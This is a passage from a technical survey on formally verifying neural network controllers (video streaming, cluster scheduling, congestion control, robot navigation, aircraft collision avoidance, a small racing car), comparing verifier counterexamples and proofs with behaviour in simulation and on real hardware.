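Many controllers, unlike those that steer by camera, read only a few numbers with clear meanings, such as download times or distances to obstacles, so engineers can state directly which inputs to check and what the policy should do there. Several groups have inspected such policies that had already scored well, and most of the policies failed at least one simple requirement. How much these failures reveal about new conditions depends on whether the failing inputs occur in practice and how many there are.

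### Checking several decisions at once

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, built a tool, whiRL, and applied it to three controllers for computer systems. Pensieve picks the resolution for each short chunk of a streamed video. DeepRM assigns waiting jobs to the processors and memory of a computing cluster. Aurora, the congestion controller from the agreement experiments, reads three statistics for each of the last ten time steps. The networks are small, with 20 to 384 neurons each.

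A poor decision may do harm only when it is repeated, so whiRL places k copies of the network side by side, one per time step, and treats them as one large network. Extra constraints tie each copy's input to the step before. In Aurora, for example, each input is a history of ten time steps, nine of which must reappear in the next input. Such constraints often allow transitions that the real environment would not. A proof then still covers the real environment, but a counterexample may contain a step that could never happen.

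A safety property rules out certain bad states. To check one, the verifier looks for inputs x₁, …, x_k that satisfy

Start(x₁) and Next(x₁, x₂) and … and Next(x_{k−1}, x_k) and (Bad(x₁) or … or Bad(x_k))

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. To find a violation, the verifier looks for a loop, a sequence that contains no good state and ends at an input it has already visited. The policy is deterministic, so the loop can repeat forever if the environment also repeats its responses.

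With n ReLUs in the network, k copies have up to 2^(kn) combinations of ReLU states. Eliyahu and colleagues checked at most ten steps, so even when they found no counterexample, a longer run could still contain one. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) addressed this in whiRL 2.0 with k-induction. For a liveness property, the verifier considers k consecutive steps from any state, not only from a starting state. If every such sequence includes a good state, every run reaches a good state at least once every k steps, however long it lasts.

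### What failed in the three controllers

| Controller | Requirement | Verdict from whiRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | If downloads are fast, do not stay at the lowest resolution | Fails at every length from 2 to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | If downloads are slow, do not stay above the lowest resolution | No counterexample from 2 to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | If the cluster is full and five small jobs are waiting, wait | Fails in one step |
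| DeepRM | If the cluster is full and five large jobs are waiting, wait | Fails in one step |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually change the sending rate | No counterexample up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually raise the sending rate | Fails with a two-step loop |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss with low delay, lower the rate at once | Fails in one step |
| Aurora | If that loss persists, eventually lower the rate | No counterexample up to 8 steps, then timeouts |

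Pensieve's failures can last for a whole short video. In the longest case, a 36-second video, each chunk downloaded in less time than it would take to play, yet the policy picked the lowest resolution for all eight chunks after the first. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that training penalised interruptions so heavily that the policy became too cautious. These runs start from a realistic state, with one chunk downloaded and an otherwise empty history, so a viewer with a fast connection could plausibly see a similar failure.

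Amir, Schapira and Katz proved that when DeepRM's queue holds five identical small or large jobs, it always prefers scheduling the second job to waiting, no matter how busy the cluster is. The earlier counterexamples were therefore "not outliers, but rather the general case". Whether this does any harm depends on how the cluster handles an attempt to schedule a job that doesn't fit. In DeepRM's original design, such an attempt has the same effect as waiting. If the tested version kept that rule, training gave the policy no reason to learn the difference, and the fault would matter only in a cluster that handles these attempts differently.

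Eliyahu and colleagues caution that they tested modified versions of all three systems. Their verifier, Marabou, could not handle Aurora's original activation functions, so they replaced these with ReLUs and retrained the network to a similar reward. They also made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic, although the originals choose at random from a probability distribution. Some of the real systems include manual rules that override the network's obviously bad decisions.

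The Aurora property about heavy loss is the most relevant to generalization. It applies when all of the last ten ratios of packets sent to packets acknowledged are at least 2, so at least half of the packets went missing. Such histories were probably rare in training, because episodes never started far above the link's capacity. In the new conditions of the agreement experiments, episodes did start that far above capacity, and nine of the 16 controllers trained on short episodes performed badly. These were different copies of Aurora from the one that whiRL inspected, but the simulated conditions closely resemble those in the property, so the counterexample pointed to a weakness that later appeared in simulation.

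### A proof that did not hold up

Amir, Schapira and Katz reported proving the last Aurora requirement in the table by k-induction, with k = 5, after about 4.5 hours of computation. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, then checked the same four Aurora requirements with their own tool and found a counterexample to that one. They attribute the conflict to an incorrect encoding of the requirement in whiRL, and write that the whiRL team confirmed the mistake.

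A second reported proof is also doubtful. Amir, Schapira and Katz describe a proof with k = 2 that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. Such a proof would rule out a two-step loop that violates this requirement, but Eliyahu and colleagues had found one. Yang and colleagues again found a counterexample.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far the failure under heavy loss extends. They let the ratios range from a lower limit up to 100 and searched for the lowest limit at which the property holds. It was about 50, so Aurora was guaranteed to lower its rate only when at least 98% of packets were being lost.

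Aurora may not be as insensitive to loss as this result suggests, because the figure of 50 could depend on the choice of 100 as the upper limit. Amir, Schapira and Katz had trained several copies of Aurora to a similar reward and compared their counterexamples. Some copies failed only if the highest ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. Since 100 is almost exactly twice the limit that Yang and colleagues found, their network may be one of these. In that case, it fails when losses fluctuate strongly, not whenever they are below 98%. Such fluctuations are plausible, because the ratio doubles if other traffic suddenly takes half of the capacity that was available on an overloaded link.

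For other copies of Aurora, the absolute size of the ratios mattered instead. Their training rewards did not reveal this difference. Amir, Schapira and Katz conclude that policies with the same reward may generalize very differently outside the training data, which is another example of underspecification.

### Robots with the same success rate

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, inspected far more policies. Each policy drives a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map. Its inputs are seven laser distances, spaced 30 degrees apart, and the target's direction and distance, and its output is a move forward, a left turn or a right turn. The researchers trained policies with three algorithms, using 52 random seeds for each, and kept five versions from each seed, each trained for a different length of time. All 780 policies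 succeeded in at least 96% of training runs.

For collisions, the verifier searched for an input in which one of the three central beams shows an obstacle close enough to hit and the robot has room to turn, but the policy drives forward. The other checks looked for loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. Checking for alternating left and right turns takes two copies of the network, while checking for a full circle takes 12, since each turn covers 30 degrees. These queries stay manageable because the beams are also 30 degrees apart. After a right turn, each beam except the rightmost repeats what its neighbour on the right measured before, so only one of the seven distances is new.

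| Violated property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision slightly left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
| Collision slightly right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| At least one of these collisions | 260 of 260 | 256 of 260 | 236 of 260 |
| Alternating loop | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
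| Full circles to either side (settled queries) | 112 of 250 | 125 of 407 | 56 of 452 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated a collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The other two were both trained with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. To choose between them, Amir, Corsi and colleagues searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each policy would still drive forward. This distance was twice as long for one policy as for the other. They preferred the policy with the shorter distance, because a robot that keeps too far from obstacles takes longer routes and may never reach a target next to a wall.

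These verdicts are useful for ranking policies, but a collision counterexample is weak evidence that a particular policy generalizes poorly. Suppose that half of the 780 policies generalize well. Only 28 policies passed all three collision checks, so even if all 28 were in this half, 93% of the good policies would have failed. All of the bad ones would have failed too, so a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.93 and barely change the odds that a policy generalizes well. A pass could be much more informative, but testing that would require comparing the 28 with the rest in new arenas.

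The collision queries also leave out how the robot got into the dangerous position. A policy that always turns away from obstacles half a metre ahead may rarely face one at 20 centimetres. Amir, Corsi and colleagues argue that without a map the robot can meet any arrangement of obstacles. It could, for example, start a run right in front of an obstacle. But the query doesn't distinguish rare arrangements from common ones.

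### When the requirement is wrong

Counterexamples are unusually easy to judge for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, because engineers can compare any strange advice a verifier finds with a lookup table that lists the right advice for each encounter. The networks were a candidate replacement for this table, which takes up more than 2 GB, while all 45 networks together take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns in either direction, then advises the option with the lowest score.

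Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of single decisions. Besides the property about a distant, slower aircraft described earlier, they proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. For one network, they proved that the advice is "strong right" whenever an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Their check timed out on a property that ruled out strong turns when the two aircraft are at very different heights.

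The most commonly violated property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. If a network has just advised a turn, it may keep doing so even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexamples were correct, but the requirement had not allowed for this intended behaviour.

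Another failure was a real fault in one network, which sometimes gave advice other than "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in a situation where only those two were acceptable. The lookup table disagreed with the network. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

Most policies have no such table to compare with. Engineers checking Pensieve have to decide whether choosing a low resolution on a fast connection is a fault or a sensible precaution, which may depend on how likely the connection is to slow down. This is harder to judge for inputs unlike the training data, because there is little experience to guide them.

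### Whether the policy gets there

Yang and colleagues report a counterexample that a policy may never reach. Their ordinary Cartpole policy was supposed to push right whenever the cart was near the left edge and moving right while the pole was leaning far to the right and falling further. The policy violated this property, although it earned the maximum reward in all 100 test episodes and had not violated the property once during 40,000 steps of training.

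The property's domain also has no upper limit on the speed of the cart or the pole. The simulator advances in steps of 0.02 seconds and ends the episode when the pole leans by more than about 0.21 radians. The domain starts at a lean of 0.15 radians, so a pole falling at 3 radians per second passes the limit in the next step whatever the policy does. A counterexample there is not evidence of how well the policy balances a pole that could still be saved.

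In Mountain Car, by contrast, the car clearly does pass through the states being checked. Yang and colleagues required that the car not accelerate left when it is moving right at high speed through the bottom of the valley. The policy violated this requirement 117 times in 120,000 steps of ordinary training, and the final policy still failed the check. Some of the violations may come from early attempts that the policy later abandoned.

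Closed-loop verification tests reachability directly by following the policy from its possible starting states. *VESPA* (2026) used it on decision-tree policies for Cartpole, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. All six selected policies had nearly the maximum average reward. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps, but none for 200. According to *VESPA*, these failures don't show up in the average reward because only a few starting states lead to them.

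VESPA's verifier overestimates what can happen, so some of its counterexamples could be false alarms. In a deterministic simulator, running the policy from the counterexample's starting state settles whether it is one. A proof over a short horizon is weak evidence. For example, ten steps of Cartpole last a fifth of a second, which is too short for most mistakes to bring the pole down.

Checking only recorded situations also avoids unrealistic counterexamples. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, did this with a simulated car that parked successfully 96% of the time. They took three situations from successful runs and used a verifier to check for dangerous outputs, such as strong acceleration towards a parked vehicle. It found none. But each query fixed every input to its recorded value, so running the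 network once would have given the same answer.

Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the laser readings, with 1,000 noisy versions of each test. At some noise levels the policy did produce the dangerous outputs, in one case in 11% of the versions. With stronger noise, which often pushed readings outside the range used in training, the car increasingly stayed still. They interpret this as a cautious habit learned from penalties for collisions. It might instead be a fortunate side effect, since nothing in training rewarded standing still in response to noise. Either way, the failure rate at moderate noise poorly predicted how the policy behaved further from the training data.

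There is less evidence from physical systems. Amir, Corsi and colleagues ran some of their flawed policies on a real Turtlebot and confirmed the unwanted behaviour that the verifier had found. The failures are therefore not just artefacts of the mathematical model, but reproducing selected failures doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary use. Some of the loops may also be fragile. In one simulated example, the robot turned left and right forever, but adding an obstacle to one side changed its readings and broke the loop.

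### Measuring the failing region

To find Γ, the set of all failing inputs, most of the methods that Marzari and colleagues review split the input domain into pieces and compute bounds for each piece. They split a piece again unless its bounds show that the property holds throughout it or fails throughout it.

The heater, for example, fails on the part of [0, 3] above 2. With exact bounds, the first split shows that [0, 1.5] is safe. The second shows that the policy fails everywhere on [2.25, 3], which is 75% of the failing region. Two more splits add [2.0625, 2.25] and raise the share to 94%. Further splits add less and less, because the unfinished piece around 2 keeps shrinking. With more inputs, the boundary between safe and failing inputs is a surface instead of a point, and covering it closely can take an enormous number of pieces.

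The earlier translation from 3-SAT also helps explain why exact enumeration is #P-hard. Each of the n inputs ranges over [0, 1]. A few ReLUs can map values up to 1/4 to 0 and values from 3/4 to 1, while subtracting a penalty for anything in between. The network then counts how many clauses the rounded values satisfy. Its output reaches the total number of clauses only if every input is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4 and the rounded values satisfy the formula.

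If the property forbids that output, each solution of the formula produces one failing box with sides of length 1/4 and volume (1/4)ⁿ. The boxes don't overlap, so multiplying the volume of Γ by 4ⁿ gives the number of solutions. A method that always computed this volume quickly would therefore also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula quickly. A verifier can stop at the first failing box, but exact enumeration has to account for all of them, and a formula with 20 variables can produce more than a million.

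Approximate methods avoid most of this work. On the aircraft collision-avoidance task where exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds, two other methods came close to PREMAP's coverage in less than a second, and they were faster on the other tasks too:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
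| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (aircraft formation flying) | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

The policy fails on every input in PREMAP's regions. The other two methods rely partly on random sampling, and up to 0.5% of what they return is wrong. That error seems small enough for finding where a policy is weak. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the regions to collect more training data, to trigger a safe fallback, or to estimate the remaining risk.

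### Retraining on counterexamples

One response to a counterexample is to train the policy not to fail there. *VESPA* reports that its counterexamples clearly improved the fine-tuning of tree policies. Yang and colleagues alternate between training and verification, and stop only when the verifier has proved every property. When the policy violates a property, their method lowers the reward by an amount that depends on how deep the input lies inside the region where the property applies and how far the policy is from satisfying the property.

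The evaluation covered seven networks on six control tasks. Four of the seven violated a property after ordinary training, and four did after training with Trainify, an earlier method that uses counterexamples to refine its description of the state space. With the new method, all seven satisfied the property, and average reward didn't fall in any case.

A separate experiment compared different penalties on Pendulum, where the policy has to swing a rod upright. Ordinary training earned an average reward of −146.5 over 20 repetitions. A fixed penalty for each violation lowered this to −153.7, which shows that such a penalty can make a policy worse at its task. The full method reached −144.8, too close to ordinary training to count as an improvement. Ordinary training had already satisfied the Pendulum property in the main experiment, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty best repairs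 a fault.

Yang and colleagues measured the rewards in the tasks' usual environments, so the results don't show whether the repairs helped in new conditions. A repair can satisfy a property without fixing the underlying problem. For example, suppose retraining adds a third term to the heater's formula:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

When a room is more than two degrees too cold, the three terms cancel, so the repaired policy never cools it, however cold it gets. A verifier would prove this property on any domain, even though the policy also switches the heater off completely in every such room.

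More ordinary training does not reliably fix violated properties either. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora and Pensieve repeatedly during training. The properties that held at the end already held very early, and Aurora's other properties did not hold at any point. In the robot policies, further training sometimes undid earlier gains. Amir, Corsi and colleagues found 21 cases in which a DDQN policy that had avoided full circles began to allow them after more training, compared with 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. Engineers who retrain a policy to repair one property therefore have to recheck all the others.

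## Case reports: verified controllers in closed loops and on real hardware

Most of the inspections above covered single decisions or a few in a row, and a controller can pass such checks and still steer into a collision. Closed-loop verification covers whole trajectories, but its result depends on the model of the aircraft or car as well as on the network. Work on aircraft collision avoidance shows that changing the model can easily change the result. Researchers also tested the verified controllers for one small racing car by driving it in a real hallway.

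### Collisions that checks of single decisions missed

Katz and colleagues proved properties of single pieces of advice from the ACAS Xu networks, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether an aircraft that follows the advice can still collide. Their assumptions favour the networks. Sensors are perfect, and the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The aircraft using the networks also keeps a constant speed, gets new advice every second, and follows it exactly and immediately. A near-collision occurs if the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation left.

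The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid and gives the networks only the rounded values. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run them on each one instead of analyzing their weights. The search starts from every near-collision and works backward. It computes the states that could have led there one second earlier, keeps those in which the networks give the advice needed for that step, and repeats. If no states remain, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a near-collision.

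Bak and Tran found such paths within a minute. They then ran the original, unrounded networks from the same starting points, and those runs also ended in near-collisions.

In one case, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the slower aircraft flies at 114. The two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if both flew straight. But after seven seconds the networks advise a right turn, and they keep advising right turns until the aircraft are 253 feet apart, 54 seconds later. The system therefore causes the near-collision. Checking single decisions would reveal this only if someone had written a property that forbids the first of those turns.

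Another path lasts 159 seconds and probably fails because of how the inputs encode direction. The angle to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from one end to the other when the intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft. At that moment the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, although the two aircraft have barely moved relative to each other.

These failures are rare among random encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, with starting states spread evenly over the operating range. About one simulation in 88,000 ended in a near-collision when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million did when their altitudes were converging. The simulations showed roughly how common failures are, but the backward search was much better at finding unusual ones. In the same-altitude simulations, the network-equipped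 aircraft was flying at 452 feet per second or less in every failure, while the search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system never has a near-collision when the speed of the aircraft with the networks is restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, both the rounded system and the original can have one. The example they give barely counts as a near-collision, with a final distance of 498.5 feet. The proof applies only to the rounded system, so an operator would have to install the rounding step to benefit from it.

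The counterexamples are more convincing because they arise even under favourable assumptions. Intruders do sometimes fly straight, so a near-collision with one shows a real weakness in the networks. But the same assumptions limit the proof, which doesn't cover an intruder that turns or a pilot who hesitates.

### How the assumed pilot changes the verdict

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved two simpler systems safe in closed loop. VerticalCAS advises an aircraft to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises it to turn. Both are open-source stand-ins for real systems. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) calls the VerticalCAS policy "highly simplified" and says it is not the system that will fly on real aircraft.

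Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into small cells, much as in the proof for the taxiing aircraft, and worked out which cells an encounter could reach. This method overestimates what can happen, so a failed proof may be a false alarm.

For VerticalCAS and an intruder in level flight, the proof held as long as the pilot's acceleration stayed within 5 ft/s² of its assumed range. The guaranteed vertical separation shrank from 390 feet with no deviation to 101 feet at 5 ft/s², just above the 100-foot limit for a near-collision. The proof failed at 6 ft/s². Even the widest successful proof allowed accelerations of only 8 ft/s² up or down while the advice was "clear of conflict". The model behind the networks' training data allowed 10.7 ft/s², so in this respect the proof covered a narrower range of conditions than training did.

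The proof also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to react. The networks might advise a descent while the pilot was still following earlier advice to climb. Once the aircraft had climbed past the intruder, the networks could switch to advising a climb just as the pilot started to descend. With a rule against repeated reversals, the proof succeeded again.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved HorizontalCAS safe with one aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and the other at 185. They could not prove safety when the two speeds were equal, or when the measured position of the intruder could be off by up to 5%. Bak and Tran later proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in closed loop at the same two speeds, in about a minute. That system has near-collisions at other speeds, so its safety at one pair of speeds did not extend to the whole operating range.

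Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compared five closed-loop verifiers on 12 benchmarks, one of them a version of VerticalCAS. The property requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds. For one initial vertical speed, three tools proved the property if the pilot always chooses the middle of the allowed accelerations, and refuted it if the pilot always chooses the worst. (A violation here is not yet a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.)

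The result can also depend on how often the controller is assumed to update. In the same competition, four tools modeled a network as updating its output every 0.05 seconds and proved that it brings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fifth tool modeled the updates as continuous and found a run that misses the range.

### Choosing a property that covers the whole trajectory

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive guarantees about whole trajectories from checks of single decisions. They start from an envelope, a rule that lists the acceptable actions in each state. Earlier mathematical work proved that an aircraft that obeys the rule stays within a certain set of states and never collides, however long it flies. The verifier then only has to show that the network picks an acceptable action in every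 state of that set.

Most single-decision proofs are therefore weak because of the property they check, not because they check one decision at a time. An engineer who requires a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead relies on intuition about what leads to safety. An envelope replaces that intuition with a proof, although the proof still depends on the equations of motion and how the pilot responds.

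Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous piece of advice except "clear of conflict". Each was larger than the networks that Julian and Kochenderfer had verified. With an intruder in level flight, two of the networks were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with between about 5,000 and 49,000 separate regions of failing inputs. In one example, a network switches from advising a climb to advising a strong descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

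These verdicts don't contradict the earlier proof for VerticalCAS, because the networks and starting points were different. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the moment the system becomes active, while Teuber and colleagues checked every state from which the envelope still guarantees safety, including states that the networks' own earlier advice might never lead to.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network to steer an aircraft away from an intruder that tries to intercept it in two dimensions. They divided the state space into 23.2 million cells, of which 185,000 were critical, meaning that the aircraft could still avoid the intruder but only by taking the right action immediately. The verifier proved 21,400 of these critical cells safe and found counterexamples in over 90% of the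 others.

By this measure the network was very unsafe, since it could fail in about 80% of the critical cells. But only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios visited a critical cell. Every scenario that ends in a collision must pass through one, so the coverage bound limits collisions to roughly 10% of scenarios drawn in the same way. If intruders became more aggressive, more scenarios might reach critical cells, which would raise the bound even though the network and the proof had not changed.

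Good average performance can hide such weaknesses. Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship through wind, and it performed very well in ordinary tests. But verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### A racing car that steers by laser

All of these results come from mathematical models and simulations. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) also tested verified controllers on a physical one-tenth-scale racing car, the F1/10. They wanted to examine the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in the model or simulator and in the physical world. The car drives through hallways joined by right-angle turns, and its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams.

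The model of the car has four variables: its position (x, y), speed v and heading θ. With u for the throttle and δ for the steering angle, their rates of change are

x′ = v·cos θ

y′ = v·sin θ

v′ = 1.633·(0.2·(u − 4) − v)

θ′ = v·tan δ / 0.45

where 0.45 is the distance in metres between the front and rear axles. Ivanov and colleagues measured the other constants on the real car and fixed the throttle at 16. The speed therefore levels off at 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 metres per second, and the network controls only the steering, by up to 15 degrees to either side.

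If a wall is d metres away and a beam meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the LiDAR model gives a reading of d/cos φ. For a wall one metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a perpendicular beam by less than a millimetre. For a beam at 75 degrees, the same turn changes the reading by about 27 centimetres. A small uncertainty about the car's heading can therefore cause a large uncertainty about the network's input.

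Corners also complicate verification. Near a turn, a beam may hit any of up to four walls, and if the verifier can't determine which, it has to analyze each possibility separately. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams, but the networks used only 21, 41 or 61.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the controllers in the simulator with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains one network to steer and another, the critic, to estimate future reward. TD3 is a later variant that uses two critics to make training more stable. The team rewarded every step without a crash and penalised sharp steering on the straights, partly because smoother controllers are easier to verify.

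The property requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to reach top speed, take the first turn and get about halfway down the next hallway.

The verifier, Verisig, translates the network into the same kind of equations that describe the car and passes both sets to a program that computes bounds on the car's possible positions. These bounds grow looser over time, so Ivanov and colleagues split the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each separately. If that failed, they tried 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres, and gave up after ten hours on the smallest pieces.

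For networks with 21 beams, each piece took one to two and a half hours on average. The network accounted for about a tenth of that time, and the car and the LiDAR model took up the rest. With 41 beams, Verisig handled 98 of the 100 pieces for one controller and did not finish another controller. It finished neither of the two controllers with 61 beams.

### Ten real runs for each controller

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the twelve 21-beam controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The main difference from the model was that some surfaces were reflective. If a surface deflects a laser beam, the scanner receives no echo, as if there were no wall in that direction. Each controller drove ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is less strict than the 0.3-metre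 clearance in the proof.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Verification | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | Proved, 0.2 cm pieces | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | Proved, 0.2 cm pieces | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | Did not finish | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | Did not finish | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | Did not finish | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
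| DDPG | 128 | Did not finish | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | Tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, the seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%). If the proofs are correct, the modelled car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall, so the six crashes must come from differences between the model and reality. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to LiDAR faults that they could not completely eliminate.

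They conclude that verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance" where the model was accurate. Verified controllers were usually safe there, but the four controllers whose verification did not finish were safe at practically the same rate, in 36 of 40 runs (90%). The proofs therefore did not help to tell safer controllers from less safe ones in the covered hallway. This isn't surprising, because running out of time during verification is not evidence of a fault.

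With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers were safe in 47 of 70 runs (67%) and the unfinished ones in 20 of 40 (50%). Five of the seven verified controllers were each safe in 9 of 10 runs, but the other two were safe in 0 and 2. Anyone who relied on the proofs for those two would have been falsely reassured, although nothing in the experiment suggests that the proofs were wrong. The model cannot produce a scan with missing walls, so the proofs don't apply to such scans.

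The uncovered runs can be used to estimate the likelihood ratio of a proof, which is how much more often good controllers have a proof than bad ones do. Suppose a controller is good if at least 8 of its 10 uncovered runs were safe. Excluding the controller on which the tool crashed, five of the seven good controllers and two of the four bad ones had a proof, so the ratio is (5/7)/(2/4), or about 1.4. If half of all controllers were good, a proof would raise the probability that a controller is good from 50% to 59%.

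This estimate is very uncertain because it effectively comes from eleven controllers in one hallway. The 110 runs don't remove this uncertainty, because runs with the same controller tend to have similar outcomes. The estimate also depends on the threshold for a good controller. With a stricter threshold of 9 safe runs out of 10, all five good controllers and two of the six bad ones had a proof, and the ratio rises to 3.

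### Easier proofs or better training

How hard a controller was to verify might be more informative than whether the proof succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that controllers needing smaller pieces may be less robust to input changes. In simulation, the paths of two such controllers varied greatly with the starting point. The five controllers that Verisig could handle in 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, compared with 2 of 20 for the two that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces.

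However, all five of the easy controllers were trained with TD3, and both of the harder ones with DDPG. The training algorithm alone predicts the results just as well, and an engineer could compare the algorithms without running a verifier. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 uncovered runs, including 9 of 10 for the one on which the tool crashed, and DDPG controllers were safe in 22 of 60.

The results within DDPG also don't support the idea that controllers that are easier to verify are safer. The two verified controllers were safe in 2 of 20 uncovered runs, while the four that were too hard for Verisig were safe in 20 of 40. With so few controllers, this difference may well be due to chance, but there is no sign that a proof helped to identify the better DDPG controllers. To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of verification difficulty, researchers would need TD3 controllers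 that are hard to verify, or DDPG controllers that are easy to verify.

Other evidence also suggests that training affects how easy a controller is to verify. In the 2025 competition, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues included two controllers that steer a simulated robot around an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of inputs to make it robust. One tool took 423 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2 seconds to verify the robust one, and two other tools could verify only the robust one. But both controllers satisfied the property in the model, so the difference in difficulty did not reflect a difference in safety there. These results also don't show whether the robust controller would do better on a real robot.

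Simulating the actual fault was more informative than the proofs. Ivanov and colleagues took four of the controllers and removed five beams at random near the corner, which resembled the pattern in one of the real crashes:

| Controller | Verification | Safe in simulation with missing beams | Safe in uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, first | Proved | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, second | Did not finish | 51% | 4 of 10 |
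| TD3, 64 neurons, first | Proved | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, first | Proved | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulation identified the verified controller that failed in every uncovered run. But Ivanov and colleagues chose the fault after seeing the crashes, so this doesn't show that they could have predicted the problem. Even though they knew about the fault, neither algorithm they tried produced a controller that could cope with missing beams.

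### Adding the faults to the model

Waite, Robey, Ivanov and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, extended the model to include the LiDAR faults. They trained a network to predict which beams the hallway will deflect, given the car's position, its heading and an ideal scan. The model then sets those beams to the maximum range. A second network, the denoiser, is meant to restore the ideal scan before it reaches the controller.

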